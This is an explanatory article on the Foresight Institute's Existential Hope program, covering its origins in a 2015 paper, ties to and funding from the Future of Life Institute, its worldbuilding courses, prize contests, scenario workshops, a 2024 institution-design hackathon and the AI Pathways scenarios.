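# The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program and its worldbuilding of good futures with AI

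## What is Existential Hope, and how is it connected to the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest?

Existential Hope is a program of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit research organization in San Francisco. Its staff get people to describe good futures, mostly ones with advanced artificial intelligence, in enough detail that others can argue with the description. They teach courses, hold prize contests, write scenarios with invited experts and produce a podcast. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, ran a similar contest in 2022 and has funded part of the program.

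Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, one of the first theorists of nanotechnology, founded Foresight in 1986, according to the Foresight Institute's *About* page. Most of its work supports science through grants, fellowships, prizes and meetings in AI, longevity, molecular nanotechnology, neurotechnology and space. Its Existential Hope program differs by producing descriptions of possible futures. According to the institute's podcast notes, the program aims to collect "positive and possible scenarios for the future", so that more people commit to a better one, and to map the developments and obstacles on the way there. *What if the future could actually be good?*, from the Existential Hope newsletter, presents existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives, though the phrase originally had a narrower meaning.

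### The 2015 definition

Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord coined the term "existential hope" in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), a four-page technical report mainly about existential risk. They test the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, which counts only extinction, with a hypothetical case. A totalitarian regime takes over the earth and uses surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the loss occurred when the regime took over.

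A definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom covers that case because it also counts the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But if the regime leaves a slight chance of escape, it is unclear whether the takeover counts as a catastrophe. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, even though people had every reason to prevent it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord answered this by using expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The reverse is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. J. R. R. Tolkien invented the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale.

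Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future has a value of 100, every other future has a value of 0, and humanity starts with an even chance of flourishing. The expected value is then 50. If the regime takes over and cuts the chance to 2 percent, the expected value drops to 2. If people then overthrow it and restore the original odds, the expected value rises from 2 to 50, which counts as a eucatastrophe even though humanity is only back where it started. If the last chance of escape disappears instead, the fall from 2 to 0 counts as a second catastrophe because it eliminates all the remaining expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's real example of a eucatastrophe is the origin of life, which may have enormously raised the expected value of the planet's future.

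A person can accept all of this and still be a pessimist, because existential hope in the 2015 sense is a probability, and it can be small. The program's newsletter turned it into an attitude, which is easier to rally people around but harder to measure. The philosopher Hilary Greaves later took up the idea in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treating it as the natural inverse of existential catastrophe and asking how useful it would be in practice. The 2015 definition also doesn't specify what a good future contains, since it uses "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. That gap matters for Foresight because its program asks people to fill it in.

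### From a website to a program

Allison Duettmann, who joined Foresight in 2015, started with a website, ExistentialHope.com. Moore (2018), writing in August, described the site as new and traced its name to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper. It had 24 topic pages on subjects from AI to life extension to nuclear war. Each page was an open Google document with a reading list and suggestions for action. Duettmann told Moore that philosophizing would not be enough and that people needed "action items and tools that spark action".

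On 26 January 2022, Beatrice Erkers asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good on the basis of evidence, "What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope?" Erkers, who posts there as elteerkers, was working with a team to redesign the "long dormant" Existential Hope website. Erkers complained that effective altruists put great effort into identifying threats to humanity, but very few offered guidance on what to aim for. The team planned a hub that would list projects and organizations working on good futures, along with a monthly email digest.

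The website dates from 2018, and the program, with a team and a plan, dates from 2022. FLI's list of its 2022 grants supports the later date because it includes the project, but Erkers's post is stronger evidence because FLI didn't publish its description of the grant until July 2023.

Duettmann and Erkers have run the program since. Duettmann was Foresight's president and chief executive until October 2026 and is now on its board, according to Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann* profile, which credits Duettmann with developing the Existential Hope concept. Peterson, Foresight's co-founder, is interim president. Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers* profile lists Erkers as the program's co-founder and director. The two have hosted the podcast, with guests such as the physicist David Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Martina Pepiciello handles the program's communications.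 Foresight also supports seven Existential Hope Fellows each year as part of a wider early-career fellowship, according to the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page.

### Worldbuilding, backcasting and AGI

The program's central method is worldbuilding, which comes from fiction and means constructing a detailed and consistent imaginary world where stories can take place. Anthony Aguirre, the cosmologist who helped organize FLI's contest, explained it using *Star Wars* in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In the *Star Wars* world, faster-than-light travel is easy, robots are no cleverer than people, and each planet has its own politics. Viewers who have learned these rules notice when something breaks them. Film studios employ people to do worldbuilding, and some universities teach it.

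FLI wanted to use worldbuilding to imagine our own world at a later date. A builder has to obey the laws of physics and explain how today's problems turned out, but doesn't have to show that the result is likely. Aguirre thinks the exercise is useful mostly because it is concrete. A forecaster can just write "self-driving cars", but someone describing a character's evening has to decide who owns the car, what happens if the passenger is drunk, and whether the car is spying.

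In 2019, FLI brought 40 or 50 people together for worldbuilding exercises at its Augmented Intelligence Summit. They came up with AI assistants that have a fiduciary duty, the kind of legal obligation a lawyer has to act in a client's interest. Aguirre credits that session with two published papers and doubts that the idea would have come up otherwise. This is an organizer's recollection of a successful session, and the summit had no comparison group, but it shows how FLI intended worldbuilding to turn invented details into real proposals.

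Backcasting, a companion technique, starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there, unlike forecasting, which starts from the present. For example, if nobody is fighting over AI in 2045, an agreement probably came first, and somebody had to be able to check compliance before anyone would sign. Aguirre argues that a society, like a person, gets closer to what it wants when it has a goal, though he does not expect the world to follow any such plan. Anna Yelizarova, the other organizer, added that good futures are harder to write than bad ones because the writer must solve problems that a dystopia can leave unsolved.

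The third idea is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people in most intellectual work. Yelizarova defined it more strictly for the contest, as AI at least as good as a human at every task. Such AI could do most jobs, including scientific ones.

### The 2022 contest

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the contest on 1 January 2022 and took entries until 15 April. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* sets out the main facts of the world, which were fixed in advance. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China maintain a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. The world is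 not a dystopia, and its prospects are bright.

Yelizarova chose 2045 because most people now living could expect to see it. The other conditions kept the world fairly stable because Aguirre wanted to change only AI, so that entrants would have to explain how such a powerful technology arrived without upsetting everything else. Some readers of the launch post thought no plausible story could meet those conditions. FLI kept the rules and added a note explaining that the challenge was to work out how wars and upsets could be avoided.

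An entry had four parts, which had to agree with one another:

- A timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one data point for each year, such as an invention, a treaty and a rise in GDP. FLI disqualified any entry that covered fewer than ten years.
- Two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045.
- Answers to 14 questions, most of them in under 250 words. How has AGI stayed safe and under control? Is there one dominant system or many? How did the world avoid an AI arms race? Others dealt with inequality, the life expectancy of the richest and poorest, human rights in two countries, and how people find fulfilment.
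- One original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, a video or a piece of music.

The questions show that FLI hoped to get people thinking more positively about the future, though Yelizarova told a reporter, "We're not trying to push utopia." They also show that FLI wanted ideas for its policy work, collaborators from outside its usual circle, and better ways to talk about risk.

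According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams entered, made up of 352 people in 44 countries. Judges picked 20 finalists in May, and the public then had a month to comment before the final ranking. Jackson Wagner, a contestant, wrote a guide to the finalists for forum readers, *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

FLI advertised up to $100,000 in prize money, but *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), a press article from that May, gives a figure of up to $140,000. The listed prizes were one of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, plus up to five extra awards of $2,000 at the judges' discretion, for a total of up to $70,000. FLI wanted people to enter as teams, so it raised the prizes for larger teams and doubled them for teams of five. The $140,000 figure is therefore almost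 certainly what FLI would have owed if five-person teams had won everything. Both figures are maximums, not records of what FLI paid.

FLI announced the results in June, and Jones (2022) congratulated one contestant, Mako, in particular in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*. Mako's winning world, *To Light*, relies on radical transparency. Before anyone releases an AI system, tests reveal what it really intends and expects. The following year FLI made a podcast series, "Imagine a World", in which Guillaume Riesen interviewed the creators of eight of the worlds. Each episode includes a notice that the ideas are not FLI's positions.

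### Core Central

One of the two second prizes went to seven researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both in Cambridge. Their world is called "Core Central" on the podcast and "Meraki" in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). It is a good example of what the rules produced, partly because it is untidy.

A single AGI system operates throughout this world. Its central hub, Core Central, is the largest supercomputer ever built and is buried in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. It directs Cores for continents and regions, and specialised Cores for matters such as health and education. Signals take time to cross the planet, and the delay is long for machines that process information this fast, so the lower Cores have to make many decisions themselves. John Burden, a member of the team, took the idea from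 the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms.

Most people never deal with a Core directly, because its mind is too alien. Instead they meet Avatars, friendly and often humanoid go-betweens who work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. When CSER announced that the team was a finalist, Burden explained that the Avatars exchange information with Core Central almost constantly but keep more individual personality than the Cores.

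The engineering leads to political change. Regional trading blocs grow into something closer to federations. Governments use the system in their decisions because it is useful, and since it works for many governments at once, it searches for choices that are fair to all of them. Countries that stayed out see the benefits and join. On the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) podcast *Imagine*, Riesen introduces humanity as already united under one government. In Burden's more careful account, the countries are about to vote on a merger when the timeline ends, so the entry just barely meets FLI's rule that the United States, the EU and China still balance one another.

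Burden envisions only one AGI because two powerful systems, even if both well-meaning, might differ slightly in what they value, and those differences could grow into a serious conflict with humanity caught in the middle. He also thinks a central authority could act on shared problems such as climate change, where each country gains by leaving the effort to others. He acknowledges that a centralized world could turn totalitarian, and hopes that people and the AI would keep each other in check. When Riesen asked whose side a local Core is on if two countries want different things, Burden was not sure how to answer. He suggested that the system might nudge people towards unity through steps that are unpopular at first, which would concern a critic of world government.

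The formal safeguard is a new United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation. Its officers, some human and some Avatars, make sure that Core Central weighs the values of many cultures. An AI system created the agency, so the officers owe their positions to the kind of system they oversee. CSER's summary gives more of the credit for safety to a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s. This only partly explains the safety, because the summary doesn't say what the researchers discovered.

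The team members wrote their parts separately and then had to make them fit together. They thought the lack of a single storyline made the result more realistic, and they are probably right. Riesen noticed how often people in the world they built are still quarrelling.

### How the two organizations are connected

Foresight and FLI are separate organizations, and the contest was FLI's alone. Existential Hope's website is more than three years older than the contest, so the program did not grow out of it. Erkers's team was rebuilding that website in the same month that FLI opened the contest for entries, and the two efforts soon became connected.

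Foresight interviewed Aguirre and Yelizarova about the contest in a podcast episode, Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding*. Aguirre then lectured in Foresight's first worldbuilding course, which was about the world of 2045, the year in which the contest was set. Foresight Institute's *Why Worldbuilding?* is a record of that lecture. In February 2024, Foresight and FLI held a hackathon together in San Francisco, where participants designed institutions for governing AI. Aguirre also lectured in a later online course, which Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* describes as a partnership with FLI.

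Meanwhile, FLI launched its own Futures program in 2023. The program uses storytelling, worldbuilding and forecasting to look for good outcomes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). FLI's project page, *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, lists its 2022 contest and its podcast as sub-projects alongside three Foresight efforts: the hackathon, the online course, and AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios that Foresight published in 2025. A reader could easily mistake all five for FLI's work.

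Money is the plainest link. FLI has made at least four grants to Foresight that bear on the program:

- $1,000,000, from FLI's 2022 grants. The project summary, in Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), describes Existential Hope as an effort to connect and coordinate people and organizations working towards good futures.
- $290,000, which FLI published in October 2023, for Existential Hope and a second Foresight program, Tech Tree. The summary in Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) also covers Foresight's technical groups, from molecular machines to space.
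- $247,000 in 2024, to design and create a worldbuilding course and toolbox. The figure comes from FLI's tax filing, as reproduced by Siviq, a website that compiles such records.
- $485,000 to expand Existential Hope and bring in more people from around the world. FLI counts this among its 2025 awards and published it in July 2026, in Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026).

The four grants were large for an institute of Foresight's size. Its total spending in 2022 was about $1.97 million, according to filings compiled by Siviq, so the first grant alone equalled about half a year of the organization's costs. The sum of the grants is not the program's budget, though, because the second grant also had to fund other work, the payments cover several years, and Foresight has other income. Since FLI funds Existential Hope and sometimes co-produces its work, its praise for the program's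 courses and scenarios is not independent.

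## How do the courses and contests work, and what have people built in them?

Foresight has taught two worldbuilding courses, and people who took them could enter their worlds for prizes. The first was taught live online, and the second is a free set of recorded lessons that anyone can take at any time. Foresight also runs a Meme Prize for entries short enough to share, which doesn't require taking a course or finishing a world.

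### The 2045 challenge

The Foresight Institute called the first course "The Worldbuilding Challenge: Co-creating the World of 2045". Participants worked on climate change, the risks of AI and the ethics of new technologies. In June 2024, Foresight interviewed the winners of the accompanying contest for its podcast.

First place went to Cities of Orare, a world that depends on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 60 cents, the traders as a group put the chance of the event at about 60 percent. According to the first-place episode of Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* interviews, AI powers this world's markets, called Orare. They improve policy-making, democracy and how the economy shares its gains. As they spread across Africa and beyond, government becomes less centralized, and health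 and the economy improve.

Suppose a city can afford either bed nets or clinics and wants to use such markets to choose the option that would lead to fewer malaria deaths. It opens one market on the number of deaths if it buys nets and another on the number if it builds clinics, and will cancel all trades on the option it rejects. If traders expect 200 deaths with nets and 300 with clinics, the city has a reason to buy nets. Anyone with better information can make money by correcting the price, so the city can learn from people its officials would not have consulted.

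But someone still has to decide that malaria deserves the money more than schools do. The prices can also mislead the city about cause and effect. If traders think the city would build clinics only during a bad outbreak, they will expect more deaths if clinics are built, even if clinics save more lives.

Rising Choir came second. Its political invention is V.O.I.C.E., a system that changes how people communicate and take part in democracy, so that people at every level of society feel included. Its episode of Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* interviews also describes cheap, plentiful energy from solar power and batteries, and a humanoid robot in every household. The episode summary lists what V.O.I.C.E. achieves but doesn't explain the hard part, how it turns millions of opinions into a decision. Orare has an advantage here because people can check forecasts, unlike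 opinions, against what happened.

In the third winner, FloraTech, AI agents help communities produce things locally. Each agent has limited powers, which should reduce the damage a fault can do. Communities would still have to trade for things that are hard to make on a small scale, such as computer chips.

All three worlds spread power out, unlike Core Central, a world with a single AGI, which won a second prize in FLI's contest. This may reflect who entered as much as what the judges liked, but it fits Foresight's own concerns. The institute's staff warn in a November 2025 newsletter, *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*, that computing power, talent and decisions about AI could become too centralized.

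### The 2025 course

Foresight launched its second course, "Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI", on the teaching website Udemy on 1 April 2025, with FLI's backing. It has five modules, each with a short video, suggested reading and an assignment, and an AI avatar guides participants through them, according to Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI*. When Foresight Institute's *Hope Drop #34* invited people to test the course that winter, the staff estimated it would take 3 to 10 hours, depending on how much of the material people explored. The program now advertises it as taking 1.5 hours, which probably leaves out most of the optional material.

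Beatrice Erkers listed twelve guest lecturers in *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*. Several deal with power and money. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asks who gets to decide AI's future. The economist Anton Korinek covers jobs, and the political economist Glen Weyl asks whether AI can help build a fairer society. Others include Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data on climate and Foresight's Christine Peterson on biotechnology and nanotechnology. The historian and novelist Ada Palmer teaches storytelling. Robert Lempert of the research organization RAND explains how to prepare for futures that nobody can predict, and Gary Ackerman teaches red teaming, which means attacking a plan to find its weak points.

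The course is for newcomers, especially people without a technical background. Erkers, posting as elte on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that it was "probably not breaking new conceptual ground" for readers already worried about AI, but hoped they would recommend it to others and contribute their own worlds.

The new course moved the target year from 2045 to 2035 and dropped AGI from the premise. Participants start from a world where AI is powerful but remains a tool under human direction, so they can avoid the hardest question in FLI's contest, how AGI had stayed safe. But they have only ten years to change laws, institutions and habits.

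### The worksheet, with Cities of Orare as an example

Participants build their world in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, which has 30 fields across the five modules. It opens with a scenario set in 2035, in which automation has badly disrupted knowledge work and policies such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) have not kept pace. Many people are being left behind, and access to AI's benefits is unfair.

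The good future that participants design is also set in 2035, so they can't let time pass until the problems go away. They can add their own values, technologies, institutions and policies, but under the instructions the problems are fixed constraints. They therefore have to show a society that is already improving while many of its people are still struggling.

The Orare team built its world before this worksheet existed, and the team's full entry may answer questions that Foresight's two-sentence summary leaves open. Even so, going through the worksheet's fields with Cities of Orare in mind shows how much each one requires.

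**Module 1** is about hope. Participants name one thing that gives them hope and explain why it matters to them. They then write a vision statement, which has to name an action, who or what it affects, and the outcome. For Orare, the statement could be "To help cities make wiser decisions by pooling what their people know".

**Module 2: technology.** This module has six fields:

- the challenge that a chosen technology helps to solve
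- one way life is different in 2035 because of it
- how AI makes the technology more powerful
- whether the AI is Tool AI, which assists people, or Replacement AI, which takes their place
- who drives its development
- what new norms or unintended consequences appear

Orare's technology is the prediction market, its challenge is making good public decisions, and better health is one of the changes in people's lives. AI's role is less clear. AI could write the questions, explain the prices to voters or do the trading, and each choice would produce a different world. If AI systems did most of the trading, for example, the prices would reflect their judgment more than the public's. Foresight doesn't name a developer or any side effects in its summary.

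In Module 3, on values, participants list three to five core values with a reason for each, then describe one governance mechanism that upholds at least two of them. Orare does this module best. Its values include decentralization and democratic participation, and its market is meant to serve both. A careful builder would also have to explain why rich traders, who can place bigger bets, don't gain more influence than poor ones.

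In Module 4, on backcasting, participants summarize their vision, then write down what happened in 2030 and 2033 and what marked success in 2035. They add an obstacle or ethical tension, other paths the world could have taken, and one action somebody could take today. Finally, they identify what is too idealistic in the plan and how to make it more realistic. Foresight's summary of Orare has no dates. One believable sequence would begin with a single city that publishes its forecasts for several years and compares them with events, so that other governments have a reason to trust the forecasts. Gambling laws would be an early obstacle.

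In Module 5, participants combine their earlier work into a finished world. They fill in the last eleven fields: the world's name, a vision statement, two technologies, the kind of AI, a new or reformed institution, a transformed sector, a major crisis and how people overcame it, why this future is desirable, a second self-critique and, optionally, a link to an image or video.

The crisis field is useful because it makes participants show how their institutions work under strain. Foresight's summary of Orare doesn't include a crisis, but, for example, investors in a drug company could bid up the forecasts for its vaccine, and the city could buy the vaccine and discover the manipulation only when deaths didn't fall. The builder would then have to invent auditors or trading rules to prevent a repeat. In the final self-critique, participants say what might be too easy in their world and what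 barrier could stand in its way. For Orare, one answer is that politicians can ignore an accurate forecast.

Participants critique their own work, so the quality of this step depends on how critical they are willing to be. The worksheet also has no field for how people keep AI safe, because the premise already puts AI under human direction.

### The AI Futures Challenge and the World Gallery

The Foresight Institute first offered prizes for these worlds in 2025, with $1,000 for the best world and four $500 prizes for institutions and for images or videos. On 12 May 2026, Existential Hope announced a bigger contest, the $10,000 AI Futures Challenge, and welcomed students and beginners.

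An unofficial copy of the program's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page lists the contest rules. Entrants had to be at least 16 and finish the free course first. They could enter alone or in a team and use AI tools. By 30 June, they had to answer a set of open-ended questions and upload any media. The best overall world would win $5,000. Five prizes of $1,000 each would go to the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and institution, and the most inspiring vision.

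The program's staff judged the entries on four criteria:

- **Imagination:** whether the world shows something new.
- **Ambition grounded in reality:** whether a reader could trace a path to it from today.
- **Coherence:** whether technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together.
- **Hopefulness:** whether the future is worth building towards without seeming naive.

Most prize categories match a field in the worksheet, but there is no prize for the best crisis, backcast or most honest self-critique. An entrant who wants to win a $1,000 prize would therefore do better to improve an invention than to look for its flaws.

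The program planned to announce the winners in mid-July 2026. A limited search found neither those winners nor the 2025 winners, so it is unclear which world won the $5,000 prize.

The program also displays worlds in its online World Gallery. While the 2026 contest was still open, the gallery had ten pages with eight worlds on the first, which implies 73 to 80 entries, including at least one staff test labelled as not real. The total has probably grown since, because the program promised to feature every contest entry. The total doesn't measure how many people took the course, because submitting a world is optional.

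The first page of the collection shows eight worlds. *Equilibrium* combines "flawless" AI with human care in medicine, *The Golden Future World* has decentralized clean energy, and *Terra Sustina* makes education lifelong. *The Open Horizon Network* and *The Dawn of the Living Council* both open by saying that the big centralized technology companies have lost their hold by 2035. This would be an enormous change in under ten years, and how it happened matters more than the change itself. Eight worlds are too few to judge the whole collection, but they suggest that people find it easier to name a good outcome than to explain what caused it.

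### The Meme Prize

Foresight launched the Meme Prize in September 2025, offering $10,000 for the best meme about a hopeful future, and closed entries on 23 November. In *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, elte (2025) complained that most of the common shorthand for the future is dystopian, such as *1984*, *Black Mirror* and "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

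Some forum readers thought $10,000 was far too much for the prize. Ben Stevenson suggested about $100, with the rest going to save children or animals. Larks replied that the more people compete, the less a prize is worth to each of them. With 100 equally good entries, a $100 prize is worth an average of $1 per entrant, too little to motivate many hours of work, while a $10,000 prize is worth $100. Nick Laing doubted that any such contest had more than a 5 percent chance of producing something nearly as powerful as "P(doom)" or *1984*. Even at 5 percent, each success would cost an average of $200,000 in prize money. That could still be a bargain for a hopeful counterpart to *1984*, but Laing also doubted that $10,000 would attract much better memes than $1,000.

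Foresight repeated the prize in 2026 with a deadline of 1 November. Existential Hope's rules allowed images, GIFs, videos of under two minutes and short written pieces. People could enter as often as they liked and use AI tools. Each entry had to be original and public, and nobody could pay to promote one. The criteria were clarity and appeal, optimism and accuracy, creativity, and "meme potential", meaning how widely people would share the entry regardless of its maker's follower count.

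A panel that included Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress Institute judged the 2025 prize, according to Foresight Institute's *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*. In 2026, the program's staff chose the finalists, and the Foresight community voted for the winner. The community is an odd choice to judge a meme meant to reach strangers, because its members already like hopeful futures. Foresight was due to announce the 2026 winner in mid-November. A limited search did not find the winner from either year.

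### How the formats compare with FLI's contest

| | FLI contest, 2022 | AI Futures Challenge, 2026 | Meme Prize, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Timeline, two stories, 14 answers, one piece of media | Answers to open-ended questions, plus media | One short piece of media |
| Fixed premises | 2045; AGI for at least five years; no major wars; bright prospects | 2035; AI still a tool; jobs disrupted; benefits unfairly shared | A realistic, hopeful future |
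| Prizes | Up to $100,000 advertised, over many winners | $10,000 over six prizes | $10,000 for one winner |
| Judging | Judges chose finalists, and the public commented before the final ranking | Program staff | Staff shortlist, then a community vote |

An FLI entry could run to about 5,500 words, plus a timeline of dozens of dated events. A participant in Foresight's course can fill most worksheet fields with a sentence or two, and the backcast has only three dates, so a newcomer can finish the worksheet in an afternoon and a teacher can use it in a class.

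The worksheet's drawback is that contradictions are easier to miss. If an FLI entrant's story had a character living comfortably without a job, the timeline had to show where the money came from, and the answer on inequality had to agree with both. On the worksheet, a participant can write "universal basic income" in one field without ever saying who pays for it. The course partly makes up for this by asking for a crisis and two self-critiques, which force participants to look for problems in the worlds they imagine.

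The shorter form is easier to enter, but it is not clear that it attracts more people. FLI received 144 entries in three and a half months, while Foresight's gallery had fewer than 80 about a year after the new course opened. The comparison is unfair to Foresight, because its prizes were much smaller and its count came before the 2026 deadline, when many people would have submitted.

Length is also a weaker sign of effort than it was in 2022, because entrants can now have AI write thousands of consistent words. A judge could learn more about how well entrants understand their own worlds by questioning them, as Riesen did when he asked Burden whose side a local Core would take.

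## What futures has the program written with experts?

Foresight has also written futures with specialists, first at a one-day workshop, then at a hackathon about institutions, and finally in a pair of long scenarios called AI Pathways. The workshop's scenarios were only a few paragraphs each. The later projects dealt more with what it would take to reach a good future.

### Existential Hope Day

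Foresight held Existential Hope Day in San Francisco on 27 February 2023, with talks, panel discussions and a scenario workshop. The speakers included the economist Robin Hanson, FLI's Anna Yelizarova and Toby Ord, who had helped coin the term "existential hope". In *Existential Hope Day 2023*, Duettmann and Erkers (2023) explain that they wanted a clearer idea of what good futures might look like and why people had neglected the subject. The attendees came up with six scenarios together, and Erkers later read them aloud in Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Special* (2023).

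- **Epistemic Revolution:** AI helps people learn much faster, and they get far better at resolving conflicts.
- **Multigenerational Habitat in Space:** people live on Earth and in spaceships with fish ponds, and energy is cheap everywhere.
- **AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing:** AI helps people make choices that match their values.
- **Good Singularity:** technology advances at a pace society can handle, and everyone has a universal basic income.
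- **Flying Cows:** unlimited clean energy powers flying e-bikes, which follow paths over the countryside.
- **Human-AI Partnership/Paretotopia:** AGI and clean energy create abundance, and AI mediates between communities of people who find meaning in the same things.

*AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing* mostly features familiar technology, such as fitness and sleep trackers, financial apps, career coaches and time planners. In this scenario, AI also studies people's past choices to find habits and biases that keep them from acting on their values. For example, someone saving for a house might learn that they overspend after sleeping badly. Social media platforms and decision markets also show users how their behaviour looks to people whose opinions they care about. The attendees expected that people would still have to make an effort, and that society would have to keep the AI aligned with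 its values.

The hard part is working out what someone's values are. If a father says his family comes first but works every weekend, an AI could go by what he says or what he does, and the two would lead to opposite advice. The scenario has no rule for choosing between them.

*Good Singularity* is the only one of the six that sets a date for its signs of progress. Within ten years, it envisions fewer wars, "windfall trusts" (presumably funds that share out AI profits) and higher approval ratings for Congress. Anyone can check these in 2033, although higher approval ratings wouldn't show that AI had caused them.

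The last scenario describes a "Pareto-optimal utopia where everyone benefits", but an outcome can be Pareto-optimal without benefiting everyone. It only has to be one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A world where one person owns everything can fit that definition, because giving anything to the others would make the owner worse off. To show that everyone benefits, the attendees would have needed to explain how people share the abundance.

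### The 2024 hackathon

A year later, on 5 and 6 February 2024, Foresight and FLI held a hackathon in San Francisco to design institutions that a good future with transformative AI might need. It brought together 61 people, including mentors and judges. According to *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024), they all started from a working definition of transformative AI as possible future AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition did not specify when the AI would arrive, who would build it, or how it would behave, so two teams could be preparing for very different technologies.

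The participants identified 36 goals and grouped the leading ones into six categories. Each person had three votes. Global governance got 40 votes, safe and ethical development 31, and human potential and agency 26, and scenario planning tied for last with 14. Teams then formed around nine goals, listed the weaknesses of existing institutions, and tried to find flaws in each other's designs. Finally, each team made a prototype, such as an app or a draft policy, and planned how to turn it into a working institution.

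Six judges scored the proposals from 1 to 100 on impact, feasibility and the quality of the prototype. Three of the judges came from the organizers: Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky from FLI, and Christine Peterson from Foresight.

**The Flourishing Foundation** won $10,000. It would research human well-being, turn the results into an index, and use the index to certify AI products and the companies that make them. It would update each rating as people reported their own experience. A fellowship and an incubator would support developers who wanted to build products that score well. The certificate would work only if buyers or investors cared about it. Users can also give high ratings to products that are bad for them, as a lonely teenager might with an AI companion that keeps them at home.

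The Global Deliberation Coordinator shared second place and received $5,000. Companies or bodies such as the United Nations would hire it to gather a representative group of people from around the world to discuss a problem and reach a decision. AI tools would make the process faster and cheaper. The team wanted customers to promise to use the service before it was built, which would give investors a reason to fund it.

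In the earlier discussion of this goal, participants complained that international bodies don't choose decision-makers at random, translate too little, and leave it unclear whether their conclusions are binding. They suggested borrowing from citizens' panels, Polis (an online discussion tool used in Taiwan), and quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and the credits needed to vote on an issue equal the square of the number of votes cast. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9, so people can show that they care strongly about an issue, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. The team's goals also include decisions "which are implemented", and that is probably the hardest goal to meet, because none of these methods makes a government obey the result.

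The other runner-up, the Scenario Planning Institution, also received $5,000, even though its category had tied for last in the vote. It would study possible futures that corporations, large nations and militaries overlook. Its staff would choose those that were important and relevant to the public, build formal models of them with experts, and publish the results for free as stories and interactive material. Participants had also suggested that people try to agree on what happens in a scenario but leave open how likely it is. Foresight took a similar approach in AI Pathways 18 months later.

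Of the other six proposals, two had unusually clear mechanisms. The Evals for Evals Institute would certify the organizations that test AI systems, so that a developer couldn't use a weak test to make a product look safe. The World Convention on Transformative AI would have countries promise to attend a conference once agreed technical warning signs appeared. Countries wouldn't have to agree now on when transformative AI will arrive, but they would still have to agree on the signs.

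Two teams planned sources of shared knowledge. One was a platform for verified information, and the other was a set of collaborative world models. The last two proposals were much more ambitious. One researcher proposed simulation software to help manage the whole Earth, and a team working on brain-computer interfaces hoped to raise everyone's baseline happiness "by three orders of magnitude", or a thousandfold.

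### AI Pathways

AI Pathways consists of two scenarios that run to 2035, one in which people rely on Tool AI and one in which they follow d/acc (decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration). The Future of Life Institute dates the project to August 2025. Foresight Institute says in the launch post that it chose these two futures because most discussion of AI's future is about AGI, short timelines or centralized control, and people often mention these alternatives but rarely work them out in detail. Each scenario has a timeline, a set of conditions that make it possible, and a list of tensions. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

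Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both reports. The launch post opens with better-known people who contributed, including Aguirre and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. Contributors gave interviews or commented on drafts, and Foresight doesn't specify who did which. It also warns against treating the scenarios as any contributor's official position.

Each scenario had 13 contributors. Contributors to the d/acc scenario included Buterin, Glen Weyl, Andrew Trask of the privacy group OpenMined, Soham Sankaran of the vaccine company PopVax, and Deger Turan of the forecasting site Metaculus. The Tool AI contributors included Aguirre, Anton Korinek, Saffron Huang of Anthropic, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, and Ord's co-author Owen Cotton-Barratt. Four of the 26 contributors work for Foresight or FLI.

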